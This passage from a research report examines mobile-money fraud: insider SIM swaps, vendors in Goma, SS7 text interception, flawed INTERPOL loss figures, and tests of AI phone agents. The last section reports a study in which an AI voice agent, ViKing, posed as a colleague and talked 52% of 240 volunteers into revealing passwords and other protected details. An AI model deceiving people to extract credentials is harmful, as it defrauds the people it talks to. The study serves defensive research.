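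Both have the year wrong. Safaricom dismissed the 113 people between April 2024 and March 2025. People Daily's *Safaricom fires 113 staff amid strengthened governance and ethics measures* quotes the company's 2025 report, which lists 113 cases, 113 dismissals and seven referrals to law enforcement for that financial year. The next report confirms this, with 118 dismissals for the year to March 2026 and 113 for the year before (Wakoba, 2026, *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases*).

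TechCabal's 95 then belongs to the year to March 2024, and Tech-ish's 33 to the year before. The 242% rise covers two years and spans a change in what Safaricom counts. Safaricom's *2024 Sustainable Business Report* (2024) attributes that year's increase in cases and dismissals to including its franchise operations for the first time. The jump from 33 to 95 is therefore weak evidence that staff had become less honest, but it does suggest that franchise workers account for much of the fraud the company finds, and that the earlier figures left them out.

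Since then, dismissals have risen slowly, from 95 to 113 to 118. In the latest year they grew by 4%, while M-PESA's active customers grew by 16%. A company that investigates more will find more cases, so even a steep rise would have been hard to interpret.

Dismissals are also a poor guide to SIM swaps in particular, because Safaricom's definition of fraud includes inflated overtime claims, missing stock and the misuse of loyalty points. Safaricom's *2023 Sustainable Business Report* (2023) lists 6, 4, 10 and 14 internal SIM-swap cases for the four years to March 2023. SIM swaps were the largest category of internal cases in the year to March 2022 (Ngugi, 2022, *Safaricom fires 24 employees for M-Pesa fraud*). For the year to March 2025, allAfrica reported 47 SIM-swap investigations. Each of these cases may have involved one stolen number or many.

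The exact match between 113 cases and 113 dismissals looks odd, because investigators normally clear some of the people they look into. Perhaps Safaricom counts only proven cases. The latest year had 118 cases, 118 dismissals and three warnings, so some cases must have ended with action against more than one person. Wakoba also points out that the company does not break down the figures by department or describe what individuals did.

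Safaricom referred seven cases to law enforcement in the year to March 2025 and 14 the following year, compared with well over a hundred dismissals in each year. Some of the other dismissals may have been for offences no worse than padding overtime. But an employee considering a bribe can see that the usual penalty is losing the job, which is a weaker deterrent for a shop assistant on a short contract than for a manager with a pension. Safaricom does sometimes go further, and its 2024 report listed two court cases it had brought itself over staff misconduct and data leaks.

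Kenyan banks have the same problem. TechCabal reported that Equity Group dismissed more than 1,200 people in May 2025 on similar grounds, and that KCB Group dismissed 34 in 2024 for fraud and negligence. If no one at the operator will help, a thief may find a willing employee at the bank that sends the codes.

### Vendors on the street

Vendors whom the operator does not employ sell and replace many of its SIM cards from franchises, small shops or roadside tables. The operator cannot watch them work, and it often learns of a fraudulent replacement only when the victim complains. If it cuts off one vendor, another may take his place the same week.

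In Goma, fraudsters tell street vendors that a thief took both their phone and their identity papers, so they have no ID to show. The vendor replaces the SIM card for 3,000 Congolese francs, a little over a dollar. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the vendors sympathize with the story and are also persuaded by easy money in a struggling economy. The fraudsters avoid established dealers, who insist on seeing identification.

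It is hard to say whether such a vendor has been deceived or bribed. He may believe the customer, and 3,000 francs could pass for an ordinary fee. He also has good reason not to ask more questions, because an honest customer whose papers were stolen would tell him the same thing. A company can dismiss an employee who took a bribe, but it will struggle to prove anything against a vendor who says he felt sorry for the customer.

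One Goma resident lost his Airtel number twice in three years. The first time, a caller claiming to work for Airtel asked him to choose five numbers to ring free at the weekend, and the fraudsters then used those numbers to get his SIM card replaced. The Princeton researchers found the same weakness at T-Mobile and Verizon, which also accepted a few familiar phone numbers as proof of identity.

These thefts do more harm when people have no alternative to mobile money. After M23 rebels took Goma and Bukavu in early 2025, the government closed the banks in both cities, and residents came to depend on their phones for everyday payments.

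Aid organisations in the country also depend on phone numbers. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, reportedly lost $1.2 million there in 2022 in a SIM-swapping fraud in which staff colluded with outsiders. More than 1,700 families did not receive their payments of about $700 each. Many of them may never have known that someone had diverted their payment, because the money never appeared in their balances.

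Safaricom trained 972 M-PESA agents in identity checks and ethics in the year to March 2026, or one trained agent for every 43,000 active customers. These agents mainly handle cash and do not necessarily replace SIM cards, but they are as hard for the company to supervise as the people who do. That year, Safaricom recovered KSh953 million linked to inflated agent commissions. Agents earn more when they report more business, so some report business that did not happen. A vendor paid for each SIM card has a similar reason not to turn customers away.

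Agents can also be victims, because the electronic balances they trade from make their numbers unusually valuable. In July 2026, police in Marsabit County, northern Kenya, arrested eight people over an alleged SIM swap that took more than Sh1.2 million (about $9,000) from one M-Pesa agent, according to Capital FM's *Eight Arrested After Alleged SIM Swap Scam Drains Sh1.2mn* (2026).

The Congolese regulator now requires fingerprints and a photograph for every new or replacement SIM card. Using someone else's fingerprint is harder than using their name, and a sympathetic vendor cannot skip the check if the system will not proceed without it. But many service centres in Goma still lack the equipment to take fingerprints, and the Institute for Security Studies found that corruption and insider collusion weaken enforcement. Among Goma's operators, Vodacom has a reputation for the strictest checks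 and will not register anyone without identification.

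## Intercepting text messages inside the telephone network

Even if an operator requires fingerprints for every replacement SIM card, criminals can still steal its customers' codes. The operator's staff can redirect texts, but so can other telephone companies, including some in other countries, through the system that lets customers use their phones abroad.

### How networks find a phone

When the market trader crosses a border to buy stock, her phone connects to a foreign network, which reports her location to her own operator. Her operator uses that location to deliver any codes her bank texts her. Second- and third-generation (2G and 3G) networks exchange this information over SS7, which they also use to set up calls, as Ofcom's *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025) explains.

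SS7 dates from 1975. Its designers assumed that only trustworthy operators would ever connect to it, so they did not build in a check on who had sent a message. Someone with access can give the trader's operator false information and have her texts delivered elsewhere. She is unlikely to notice, because her SIM card stays valid, unlike after a SIM swap, and she did not request the text that fails to arrive.

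The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, warns in *Digital financial services security recommendations* (2026) that USSD sessions, which wallet menus use, also rely on SS7 and that attackers can intercept them. In principle, this exposes even a payment that the trader approves with her PIN alone. However, the thefts that banks and operators have confirmed all involved codes that banks sent by text.

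### Thefts from bank customers

In mid-January 2017, thieves emptied bank accounts in Germany after redirecting the texts that confirmed transfers. The operator O2-Telefonica told the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the attack had come from a foreign operator's network, according to IBTimes UK's *SS7 hack*. The thieves also needed each victim's phone number and online-banking login, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans’ bank accounts*. O2-Telefonica's confirmation is strong evidence that the theft happened, but the newspaper did not disclose which banks the thieves robbed or how much they took, and the number of victims is not public.

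WIRED (2017) suggested that the German thefts might finally push the industry to secure SS7. Two years later, Motherboard's *Criminals Are Tapping into the Phone Network Backbone to Empty Bank Accounts* identified Metro Bank as the first British bank publicly known to have suffered such an attack. The bank confirmed the attack but said that very few of the affected customers were its own and that none of them had been left out of pocket. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, confirmed that criminals were intercepting texted codes to get into bank accounts.

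Motherboard's sources disagreed about how often this happened. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, knew of "a small number of incidents". Karsten Nohl, a longtime SS7 researcher, said that Metro Bank was not an isolated case and that his banking clients were seeing more of these attacks. Graeme Coffey said the attacks had hit customers on several continents, but he was head of sales at AdaptiveMobile, which sold protection against them. Banks have a reason to play down the attacks, because they want customers to trust their codes. The NCSC has less of a stake than either, but it gave no numbers.

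### Companies that carry codes in bulk

The middlemen who carry a text can read it without diverting it, so the customer still receives the code and sees nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports examined the traffic of a Swiss company, Fink Telecom Services, and found that login codes from more than 1,000 companies had passed through its network. The senders included Google, Amazon, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and the messaging apps WhatsApp and Signal. Many of the texts showed the account name with the code and phone number, so a thief would not have to work out which account the code opened.

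The data covered one week, according to Commsrisk's *Researchers Use Leaked Data to Demonstrate SMS Fraud and SS7 Surveillance*. Google had sent 100,000 of the texts to people in 80 countries. Meta had sent 50,000 for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the dating app Tinder had sent 40,000. Lighthouse Reports wrote of millions of codes and logins, 9to5Mac, citing Bloomberg, of about 1 million messages, and Commsrisk of several hundred thousand. These totals may differ partly because some counted data packets and others counted texts. Even at the lowest total, one little-known company would have handled tens of thousands of codes a day.

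The company's founder, Andreas Fink, had also worked as a contractor for the surveillance industry, offering to locate phones for government agencies and spy companies. The leaked week included about 150 attempts to locate particular people. Lighthouse Reports had earlier linked Fink's network to break-ins at email accounts in South-East Asia and cryptocurrency wallets in Israel. Fink denied some of these events and blamed others on his customers' customers.

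Meta responded by telling its partners not to use Fink Telecom for its messages. Commsrisk criticised Google, which had sent twice as many texts as Meta through Fink Telecom, for staying silent. Neither company's customers could have avoided the risk, because they did not choose the route.

### Who can get access

Every mobile operator has access to SS7, and some have sold that access to others. Operators route SS7 messages to one another using special phone numbers called Global Titles, which they never assign to customers. Some British operators leased these numbers to other companies. Ofcom counted 85 leasing arrangements with 75 companies. Most of the companies gave ordinary reasons, such as running a small mobile brand on a larger operator's network. Leasing also hides who is sending a message, because the message seems to the receiving network to come from the established operator that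 owns the number.

Ofcom commissioned a study from Enea, which bought AdaptiveMobile and supplies signalling firewalls to many operators. Enea linked thousands of Global Titles with Britain's +44 code to malicious activity between January 2020 and February 2024. It ranked the code sixth in the world as a source of threats. The code ranked third in a cruder count of all suspicious messages, which includes messages from misconfigured equipment and some fraud checks.

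Ofcom then compared Enea's examples with operators' records. About 40% of the suspect numbers belonged to three operators that leased numbers out. Another 30% belonged to four operators that had told Ofcom they did not lease numbers. About a quarter came from ranges Ofcom had not allocated to anyone.

Ofcom banned new leases of Global Titles on 22 April 2025 and existing ones a year later, and the last exceptions expired on 22 October 2026. More than half of Enea's examples did not come from known leases, so Ofcom also tightened its rules against operators misusing their own numbers and against anyone using unallocated ones. These rules bind only holders of British numbers. Lighthouse Reports found that Fink Telecom was also using Global Titles from Namibia and Chechnya. In a statement that Ofcom (2025) published with its decision, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, urged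 other countries to adopt the same ban.

In 2017, access to SS7 cost about €1,000, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung figure quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Criminals are Now Exploiting SS7 Flaws to Hack Smartphone Two-Factor Authentication Systems* (2017). An undercover Motherboard reporter received an offer of around $10,000 that year. Both prices are nine years old, and Motherboard suspected that some of the services criminals advertise are fake.

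Spies use the same access, and most of the evidence from Africa and Asia is about them. Ofcom cites research by Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, that traced the surveillance of phone users in African countries to Gmobile, an operator owned by Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security. *The Hidden Global Battlefield* (2022), a set of slides from a talk by Enea AdaptiveMobile Security, describes a group that intercepted the calls and texts of prominent people, many of them with links to Russia. The attackers' messages appeared to come from an African mobile operator group.

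The newest case involves login codes. *SilentAir Hijacks Asian Telecom Networks to Intercept SMS 2FA Codes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a group used compromised equipment inside Asian mobile operators to intercept the calls and texts of selected people, most of them in Taiwan. Enea, which published *The Enemy Within. Tracking LIMINAL PANDA and SilentAir through Mobile Networks* (2026) on 11 November 2026, calls the group SilentAir. *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a state-level actor.

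For some targets, login codes began to arrive as soon as the interception started. Wes (2026), in *[DEEP RESEARCH] The Trusted Carrier Was Also the Attack Source* reads this as a sign that the group was trying to get into the targets' other accounts, not as proof that it succeeded. That is fair, although the timing is hard to explain as coincidence. A ban on leasing would not have stopped SilentAir, because it worked from inside genuine operators.

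### Rarer than SIM swaps, as far as anyone can tell

An ordinary customer is far more likely to lose money to a SIM swap, or to a caller who talks her out of a code, than to interception. The two confirmed sets of bank thefts by interception are years old, and the British one involved few people. SIM swaps are common enough that a fraud-prevention service counts them every year and police in Kenya keep arresting people over them.

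The true number of interceptions must be higher than the confirmed number. A SIM swap cuts off the victim's phone service and creates an entry in the operator's records. Interception leaves traces only in signalling records, which an operator may not keep or examine, while the bank's records show a correct code entered on time. Ofcom considers the harm difficult to quantify because the activity is secret, and it learned of some suspect operators only from Enea's data. A customer who says she never shared her code may be telling the truth, but her bank may be unable to confirm it.

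Hidden cases are unlikely to make interception as common as SIM swaps, though, because most thieves have cheaper options. A thief who intercepts messages must still steal a password, and must also pay for network access. If access costs $10,000, the thief would have to steal the equivalent of about 590 average mobile-money transactions to break even. In Goma, a street vendor will replace a SIM card for a little over a dollar. Interception makes more sense for someone who already has access or a list of victims with large balances.

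Coffey told Motherboard that the gangs behind the bank thefts were a small, closed group of professionals who would not want to resell their access for fear of exposure. If he was right, this also limits the number of thefts, because the technique cannot spread as OTP bots did if nobody rents it out. Government agencies and surveillance firms have different incentives, since they may gain more from reading one politician's messages than a thief gains from emptying a hundred wallets.

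The official warnings are mostly about spies too. In late 2024, after hackers aligned with the Chinese government had broken into American telephone networks, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told "highly targeted individuals" not to use texts as a second factor because texts are not encrypted, Gizmodo reported. CISA updated its guidance on 24 November 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *CISA’s Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*. A day later its French counterpart, ANSSI, published *Threat landscape about mobile devices* (2025). Both agencies advise against texted codes, according to heise online's *Smartphone Security Tips from CERT-FR and CISA*. By June 2026 American authorities were giving similar advice to the general public, but because of a sharp rise in SIM swaps, as Andersen (2026) reported from Sweden in *Därför kan ett SMS kosta dig dina konton*. A texted code is still no worse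 than having no second factor, as the NCSC noted when it confirmed the British thefts.

### Firewalls and home routing

Customers can do nothing about SS7, so operators have to provide the defence. A signalling firewall inspects messages from other networks and blocks those that an outsider has no good reason to send. With home routing, a customer's operator receives all her texts itself and forwards them to her, so the sender's network never needs to know her location.

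Home routing mainly keeps information about the customer away from outsiders. It does less once someone has given her operator false information, because the operator then forwards the text to the wrong place. Firewalls can catch only some of that false information. Ofcom explains that some harmful signalling messages are of the same types as legitimate ones, so an operator that blocked every message of those types would cut off its own customers abroad. Attackers also keep changing their methods.

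The best figures on how many operators use these defences are old. The ITU's 2019 *Technical report on SS7 vulnerabilities and mitigation measures* draws on a survey of European operators by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Of the operators surveyed, 87.1% had home routing and 71.8% filtered some signalling traffic, but only 28.2% had a signalling firewall. About three-quarters named cost as the obstacle.

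The ITU also surveyed regulators and operators in developing countries, and most did not know that these defences existed. Among those who did, fewer than 10% had put them in place. The summary of the same report puts the figure at under 0.5% of operators in developing countries. The two figures are consistent if the first covers only respondents who knew of the defences and the second covers everyone, but the report does not explain the difference. In either case, mobile money was spreading fastest where phone networks had the least protection.

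Some operators have surely bought firewalls since then. But GSMA's *Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape 2023* still warned that operators without them would "continue to suffer the consequences". In 2026, the ITU was still urging regulators to set minimum standards and require operators to report attacks.

Moving to newer networks offers only limited protection. Fourth-generation (4G) networks use a different signalling system, but in many countries a phone on 4G or 5G also stays registered on the older networks so that it can fall back on them where coverage is poor. An attacker can therefore still reach it through SS7. The ITU warns that attackers can also use what they learn from an old network against a new one, and that an operator watching only one of the two would miss this. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (2026) documents two surveillance campaigns that tracked phone users,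 at least one of which combined 3G and 4G signalling, and warns that such operations can go undetected for years.

British operators have promised to switch off 2G and 3G by 2033. They will need to keep their SS7 connections after that, because their customers will travel to countries that still use the old networks. The market trader may be in one of those countries, with a basic handset that cannot use newer networks.

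Her wallet provider can limit the damage in the meantime. The ITU recommends capping how much a customer can send through the USSD menu, and it tells operators to keep PINs out of their logs. It also suggests checking that a menu session comes from the customer's registered SIM card. That check relies on the same signalling that an attacker may have tampered with, so the ITU advises providers not to treat it as proof on its own.

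In 2019 the ITU attributed the slow progress to operators having no financial reason to spend on preventing fraud against financial services, because they were not liable for it. In 2026 it proposed that regulators make both operators and financial providers bear the losses. An operator that runs its own wallet already has some reason to protect it, since a wave of thefts would drive customers away. It has much less reason to protect the codes that banks send to the same phones, and a liability rule would make the most difference there.

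## What the loss figures show

A regulator that wants operators and banks to share the cost of fraud needs to know roughly how much thieves take. The most widely quoted figures for mobile money in Africa come from INTERPOL, and several of them do not measure what they appear to.

The *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (INTERPOL, 2026), published in June, combined survey answers from 36 African countries with data from security companies and press reports. INTERPOL reported that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya rose by 327% in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards issued and an estimated $3.8 million stolen from mobile wallets. Mwanaspoti used the shilling equivalent in its headline, *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack*.

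### From 11 investigations to 47

INTERPOL's footnote for these numbers leads to a single news story, which Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, published in October 2025 and allAfrica republished. The story reports the 327% increase but not the 123,000 SIM cards or the $3.8 million. The percentage comes from Safaricom, whose internal investigations into SIM swaps rose from 11 in one year to 47 in the next.

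INTERPOL presented a count of investigations at one company as the growth of a crime across a country. It also gave the wrong period, because Safaricom's reporting year ended in March 2025 and nine of its twelve months fell in 2024. Safaricom had investigated only 4 to 14 SIM-swap cases in each of the previous five years, so an increase of 36 cases was enough to produce a very large percentage rise.

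The rise in Safaricom's SIM-swap investigations from 11 to 47 may overstate the real change. Over the same period, its investigations into unauthorised access fell from 92 to 57, so the total for the two categories barely changed, from 103 to 104. An employee who carries out a fraudulent swap usually has no legitimate reason to access that customer's account, so an investigator could reasonably file the case under either category. The offsetting changes may be a coincidence, but Safaricom may also have found about as much misconduct as the year before and classified more of it as SIM swapping.

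### The Fuliza loans

The 123,000 SIM cards come from a different case. In February 2023, Kenya's Directorate of Criminal Investigations announced the arrest of eight men over a fraud against Fuliza, an overdraft service for M-PESA customers that Safaricom runs with two banks. Condia's *Inside the card fraud that claimed $4M from Safaricom* (2023) recounts that the fund's managers noticed an unusual jump in unpaid loans and went to the police in August 2022. Detectives found that more than 123,000 new phone numbers had signed up for Fuliza and borrowed money.

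According to the police, one suspect used his access to the government's identity card database to invent identity numbers and register SIM cards with them. Abuya (2023), in *Scammers Breached National Registration Bureau to Fraudulently Register SIM Cards*, reports that he then sold the cards to the other suspects. They borrowed and repaid small sums until the lender offered larger loans, then took one last loan on each number and threw the card away.

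The men registered new numbers under false identities, and the money came from a lender rather than from customers' wallets. Nobody lost a phone number, so this was not SIM swapping. The two frauds need different defences, because stricter checks on replacement SIM cards would not have stopped men who never asked for one.

The $3.8 million probably comes from the Fuliza case too. The police put the loss at "close to Sh500 million", while ITWeb Africa's *Kenyan authorities uncover major mobile money fraud* (2023) puts it at over Sh500 million and Condia at over $4 million. The shilling has since lost value. At the rate Mwanaspoti used, about 129 shillings to the dollar, Sh500 million comes to $3.9 million, and a slightly smaller sum would come to $3.8 million. The amounts fit well, but that does not prove where INTERPOL got its figure.

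The average loss also fits overdraft fraud better than SIM swapping. Spread over 123,000 SIM cards, $3.8 million is about $31 each, which is a plausible overdraft for a new customer but very little to take from a stolen number. The two Kenyan SIM-swap cases from 2026 that Techpoint Africa mentions involved roughly $3,500 and an alleged $9,000. The number of cards is also implausibly high for SIM swaps. If Safaricom's rate of 40 malicious swaps per 750,000 transactions refers to SIM replacements, 123,000 fraudulent ones would require 2.3 billion replacements.

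INTERPOL may have received a separate Kenyan count that happened to match the old one, but the simpler explanation is that someone merged a 2022 loan fraud with a 2025 news story. If so, nobody outside Kenya's operators knows how many SIM swaps took place there in 2025. Safaricom reports that fraudulent swaps have fallen by 65% since it introduced a new checking system.

INTERPOL's evidence on Kenya's neighbours is no stronger. It states that Tanzania and Rwanda "reported similar patterns", but also that attempted mobile fraud in Tanzania fell by 19% after the authorities enforced SIM registration more strictly. Successful thefts can rise even as attempts fall, but INTERPOL doesn't give the number of thefts in either country.

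### Two police operations

Citing a Microsoft report, INTERPOL reported that cybercrime losses across Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and that the number of victims grew from 35,000 to 87,000. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) describes the same sums as the "total value of cybercrime" and credits the World Economic Forum.

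The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025) correctly labels the figures as the results of two police operations called Serengeti, and its source was INTERPOL. INTERPOL's operational results had thus passed through two other organisations and come back labelled as Africa's losses. The losses were not purely African either, since the Associated Press story in The Star, *Interpol clamps down on cybercrime and arrests over 1,000 suspects in Africa* (2024), gives the sum for the first operation as financial losses "worldwide".

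The loss total from a police operation covers the cases in that operation, so one large case can change it. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) attributes 65,000 victims and an estimated $300 million in losses to a single investment fraud in Zambia. The last column of the table excludes that case.

| | Serengeti, September–October 2024 | Serengeti 2.0, June–August 2025 | Serengeti 2.0 without the Zambian case |
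|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $193 million | $485 million | about $185 million |
| Victims | 35,224 | 87,858 | about 23,000 |

Without Zambia, both losses and the number of victims would have fallen. INTERPOL still attributed the rise mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen login details and automated deception. When it described the Zambian fraud, it mentioned advertising campaigns for cryptocurrency investments but not AI or stolen logins.

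In the same paragraph as the $484 million figure, INTERPOL estimated that cybercrime did at least $5 billion of direct damage in Africa in 2025, about ten times as much. The footnote cites a report on Kenya by Serianu, a security company. Neither total separates mobile money losses from losses to ransomware, company email fraud or fake investments, so neither shows how much wallet customers lost.

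### What 36 countries answered about AI

INTERPOL's most quoted figure on AI has a similar problem. According to the report, 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". A single case cannot involve AI occasionally, so these words make sense only as answers to a question about how often investigators come across AI. INTERPOL's chart lists them beside "rarely", "never" and "not sure".

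The arithmetic supports this reading. Of 36 countries, 17 is 47% and 3 is 8%. The combined 20 countries are 55.6%, which would normally round to 56%. INTERPOL's 55% is the sum of the two rounded percentages.

In the survey, 20 of the 36 countries said they had seen AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. A country that had come across two faked videos could have given that answer, and a small island state counted as much as Nigeria. In a press release that August, INTERPOL (2026) went further, announcing that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa".

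The survey cannot establish the true share, which could still be high. It found that only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and an investigator who cannot recognise a synthetic voice will not report one.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints from the public in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893.3 million, according to Security Point Break (2026). That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, based on the totals of 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

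However, a complaint that mentions AI does not always describe a crime committed with it. Victims of a fake "AI trading" platform will mention AI even if the thieves used none, and this group could be large, since investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Other victims may never learn that the voice that fooled them was cloned. The FBI's 2% therefore measures how often victims mention AI, in a country where few people keep their money in a mobile wallet.

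A smaller distortion concerns mobile money itself. INTERPOL wrote that 97% of the surveyed countries (35 of 36) had reported mobile-money fraud. Mwanaspoti turned this into 97% of countries "identifying it as their most common scam", but the INTERPOL figure does not show how common the fraud was compared with other scams.

### Figures that have lost their source

Another popular claim is that Africa loses $4 billion a year, 43% of it to SIM swaps. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives $4 billion as the estimated annual cost of identity theft in Africa. Identity theft includes much more than SIM swaps, such as the Fuliza scheme.

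No known survey or set of police records supports the 43% figure. Taken literally, it implies that SIM swaps cause $1.7 billion in losses a year, about a third of INTERPOL's estimate for all cybercrime on the continent. The claim should be dropped until someone can show its source.

An even less likely estimate, that SIM-swap scams affect 25% of Kenyan mobile subscribers, appears in a News Trends (2026) article about a company's system for monitoring phones and SIM cards. M-PESA alone has about 42 million active customers, and a quarter of them would be more than ten million people.

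The figure probably comes from a 2018 survey. The Standard's *Myriad Connect* (2018) reports that over 25% of respondents in Kenya to a survey by that technology company had been victims of SIM-swap fraud. This link is a guess based on the matching percentage and country. If it is right, a 2018 result about survey respondents was being repeated by 2026 as a fact about all Kenyan subscribers.

### Counts that someone can explain

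Better figures exist, although most are narrower than a reader would like, and none covers mobile money across more than one country.

**United States.** *A deep dive into the growing threat of SIM swap fraud* (Meda, 2025) gives the FBI's 2023 figures for SIM swaps as 1,075 cases and losses of nearly $50 million, an average of about $46,000. A few very large thefts can raise such an average. Meda also describes one cryptocurrency case over which T-Mobile had to pay $33 million. In the FBI's 2025 chart of "cyber threats", SIM swaps account for 7% of complaints, against 39% for ransomware and 36% for data breaches. That share does not show whether SIM swaps have become more or less common since 2023.

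The FBI's figures are useful for tracking trends because people file complaints in much the same way each year. The figures are a poor guide to losses in Kenya or Ghana, where a victim is more likely to lose a mobile money balance than a large cryptocurrency holding.

**United Kingdom.** Cavaglieri reported that Cifas recorded 38% more SIM swaps in 2025 than in 2024. News Trends cites an earlier Cifas figure, a rise of more than 1,000%, which must refer to 2024. Together, these increases mean the count grew at least fifteenfold in two years.

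The fifteenfold rise may mean that thieves became that much more active, but it started from what must have been a small number and could also come from organisations getting better at spotting SIM swaps or more willing to record them. The 38% figure is more informative because SIM swaps were already a familiar category in both of the years it compares. Cifas counts cases, so its figures do not show how much money thieves took.

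South Africa loses R5.3 billion a year to telecommunications fraud, and nearly 60% of that is mobile-banking fraud that relies on SIM swaps, according to BusinessTech's *Warning to anyone with a smartphone in South Africa* (2026). That share would be about R3.2 billion, by far the largest national SIM-swap figure in Africa. BusinessTech does not name a source, so it is unclear whether the operators, the banks or both supplied the figures.

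The R5.3 billion figure is best treated as an informed guess until it can be tied to case records. The natural place to check is the South African Banking Risk Information Centre, which the country's banks run to share information about crime. The Standard cites it as reporting in 2018 that SIM-swap incidents had more than doubled in a year. That count comes from people who see the cases, but it is eight years old and doesn't include a rand value.

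Criminals stole Sh810.68 million (about $6.3 million) through mobile banking in Kenya in 2024, up from Sh182.41 million the year before. Mwanaspoti published both sums without naming their source, but they are at least exact amounts for a defined channel. SIM swaps can only account for part of the total, because the sums cover every kind of theft through mobile banking, including theft using codes that customers read out to callers and passwords taken from fake websites.

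Safaricom's own percentages are harder to use. People Daily reported that, according to the company's 2025 report, new detection models "reduced fraud by 87 per cent". Mwanaspoti, citing the company's latest annual report, wrote that mobile-banking fraud cases had "surged 87 percent". Both could be true, since the two statements may cover different years and different kinds of fraud, but nobody outside the company can tell without the number of cases behind each.

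**Ghana.** Customers lost $1.3 million to mobile-money fraud in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Fourth Estate, a Ghanaian news outlet cited by INTERPOL. This is the only national figure here that covers mobile money specifically. It is small, at about five cents for each of Ghana's roughly 27 million active accounts. If victims reported only a tenth of what they lost, the yearly loss would be about $52 million, or roughly $2 per account.

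Almost no customer loses that average amount. Most lose nothing, while a trader who loses her working capital may have to close her stall. The $3,500 that the Kenyan woman lost after someone took over her number equals about 200 average mobile-money payments. The average still matters to a provider because it limits how much a new check can cost per customer before it costs more than the fraud. A provider planning around $1.7 billion in SIM-swap losses would reach very different conclusions from one planning around Ghana's reported losses.

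### Why so many thefts go uncounted

All these counts miss some thefts. A woman who loses the equivalent of $15 may decide that a day at the police station would cost her more than she could recover. Someone whose aid payment went to another phone may not know it was stolen. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. In INTERPOL's survey, 89% of countries named under-reporting as a problem, citing fear for reputation, a lack of formal ways to report, and uncertainty about what the law requires. INTERPOL was writing about ransomware, but an operator whose staff have been selling SIM swaps has the same reasons for silence. Safaricom passes only a small share of its internal fraud cases to the police.

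A theft may be missing from the SIM-swap figures even if the victim reports it. Johan van Graan, a former chief risk officer at Vodacom, told Moneyweb Radio that a SIM swap is the "enabler" that lets criminals intercept a code, and that the theft itself takes place outside the telephone network, when the criminals log in to the customer's bank or social media account. The operator therefore sees a replaced SIM card but no missing money, while the bank sees money taken with a correct code.

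The thieves who targeted Beth, the Lebara customer, spent about £3,500. Lebara had a record of a SIM change, and two banks and PayPal had records of payments she disputed. If each company reported only what was in its own records, the statistics could gain one SIM swap with no loss and three cases of unauthorised spending with no SIM swap. The total for SIM-swap losses would then include none of the £3,500, even though all four companies had reported the crime.

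Joanne's case could be missing from the loss figures for another reason. She lost her number for ten days and could not get into her bank and email accounts, but Cavaglieri does not mention any stolen money. If none was taken, a series that counts pounds would leave her out, though one that counts stolen numbers would include her. She did not expect the police to count her case at all. She told Which? that a burglary would be a crime the police could act on, not "something that disappears into a black hole".

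Counting by channel can also overstate losses. If South African operators include a bank theft in telecommunications fraud because it began with a SIM swap, and the bank includes the same theft in its own losses, adding the two totals counts the money twice. The recorded number of SIM swaps is probably too low, but the sums that newspapers attach to them are often too high.

Banks could fix this without a new survey by noting, when they refund a customer, whether her SIM card had changed shortly before the theft. The total would then show how much money SIM swaps cost. But the bank would need the date of the change, which only the mobile operator has, and even police struggle to get it in much of Africa. INTERPOL found that telecom companies often refuse to share SIM-swap logs without a court order, which can take weeks.

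## What AI agents have been shown to do by phone and chat

Loss statistics cannot show how much phone fraud AI carries out, because bank and operator records don't reveal whether the victim was talking to a person or a program. An AI voice agent is software that holds an open-ended phone conversation using a language model and synthetic speech. Researchers have tested voice agents and text-only chat agents on volunteers, simulated conversations between language models, and examined services that criminals sell. Volunteers react as people do, but they have little of their own to lose. Simulations can produce a thousand conversations at low cost, but they involve no people. A criminal service is good evidence that someone wants to steal with the technology, but usually not that anyone has lost money to it.

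### Calls to 240 volunteers

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most detailed phone experiments, though it is already old. The researchers tested ViKing, an AI voice agent they had built at the University of Lisbon from commercial services.

Researchers recruited 240 people online and asked each to play a secretary at a fictitious company. A web page gave the volunteers details they could share with anyone, such as the company's address and opening hours. It also gave them details to protect: the chief executive's direct phone number and the secretary's username, password and social security number. Each volunteer then answered three phone calls. Two of the callers had harmless business, such as arranging a parcel delivery. The other posed as a colleague or business partner and tried to obtain one of the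 protected details. The volunteers did not know that software was making the calls or that any caller was dishonest.

ViKing got the protected information from 124 of 240 volunteers (52%). The researchers had divided the volunteers into four equal groups and given each group a stronger warning than the last.

| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Disclosed protected information, out of 60 |
|---|---|
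| Behave professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 (38%) |
| Be careful, because phone fraudsters have targeted this company before | 20 (33%) |

Telling volunteers what to protect seems to have helped more than telling them that fraudsters had phoned before. This supports naming one-time codes in bank warnings instead of telling customers to be careful in general. But the volunteers heard the warning shortly before the call, while a bank customer may have last thought about her bank's warning months ago.

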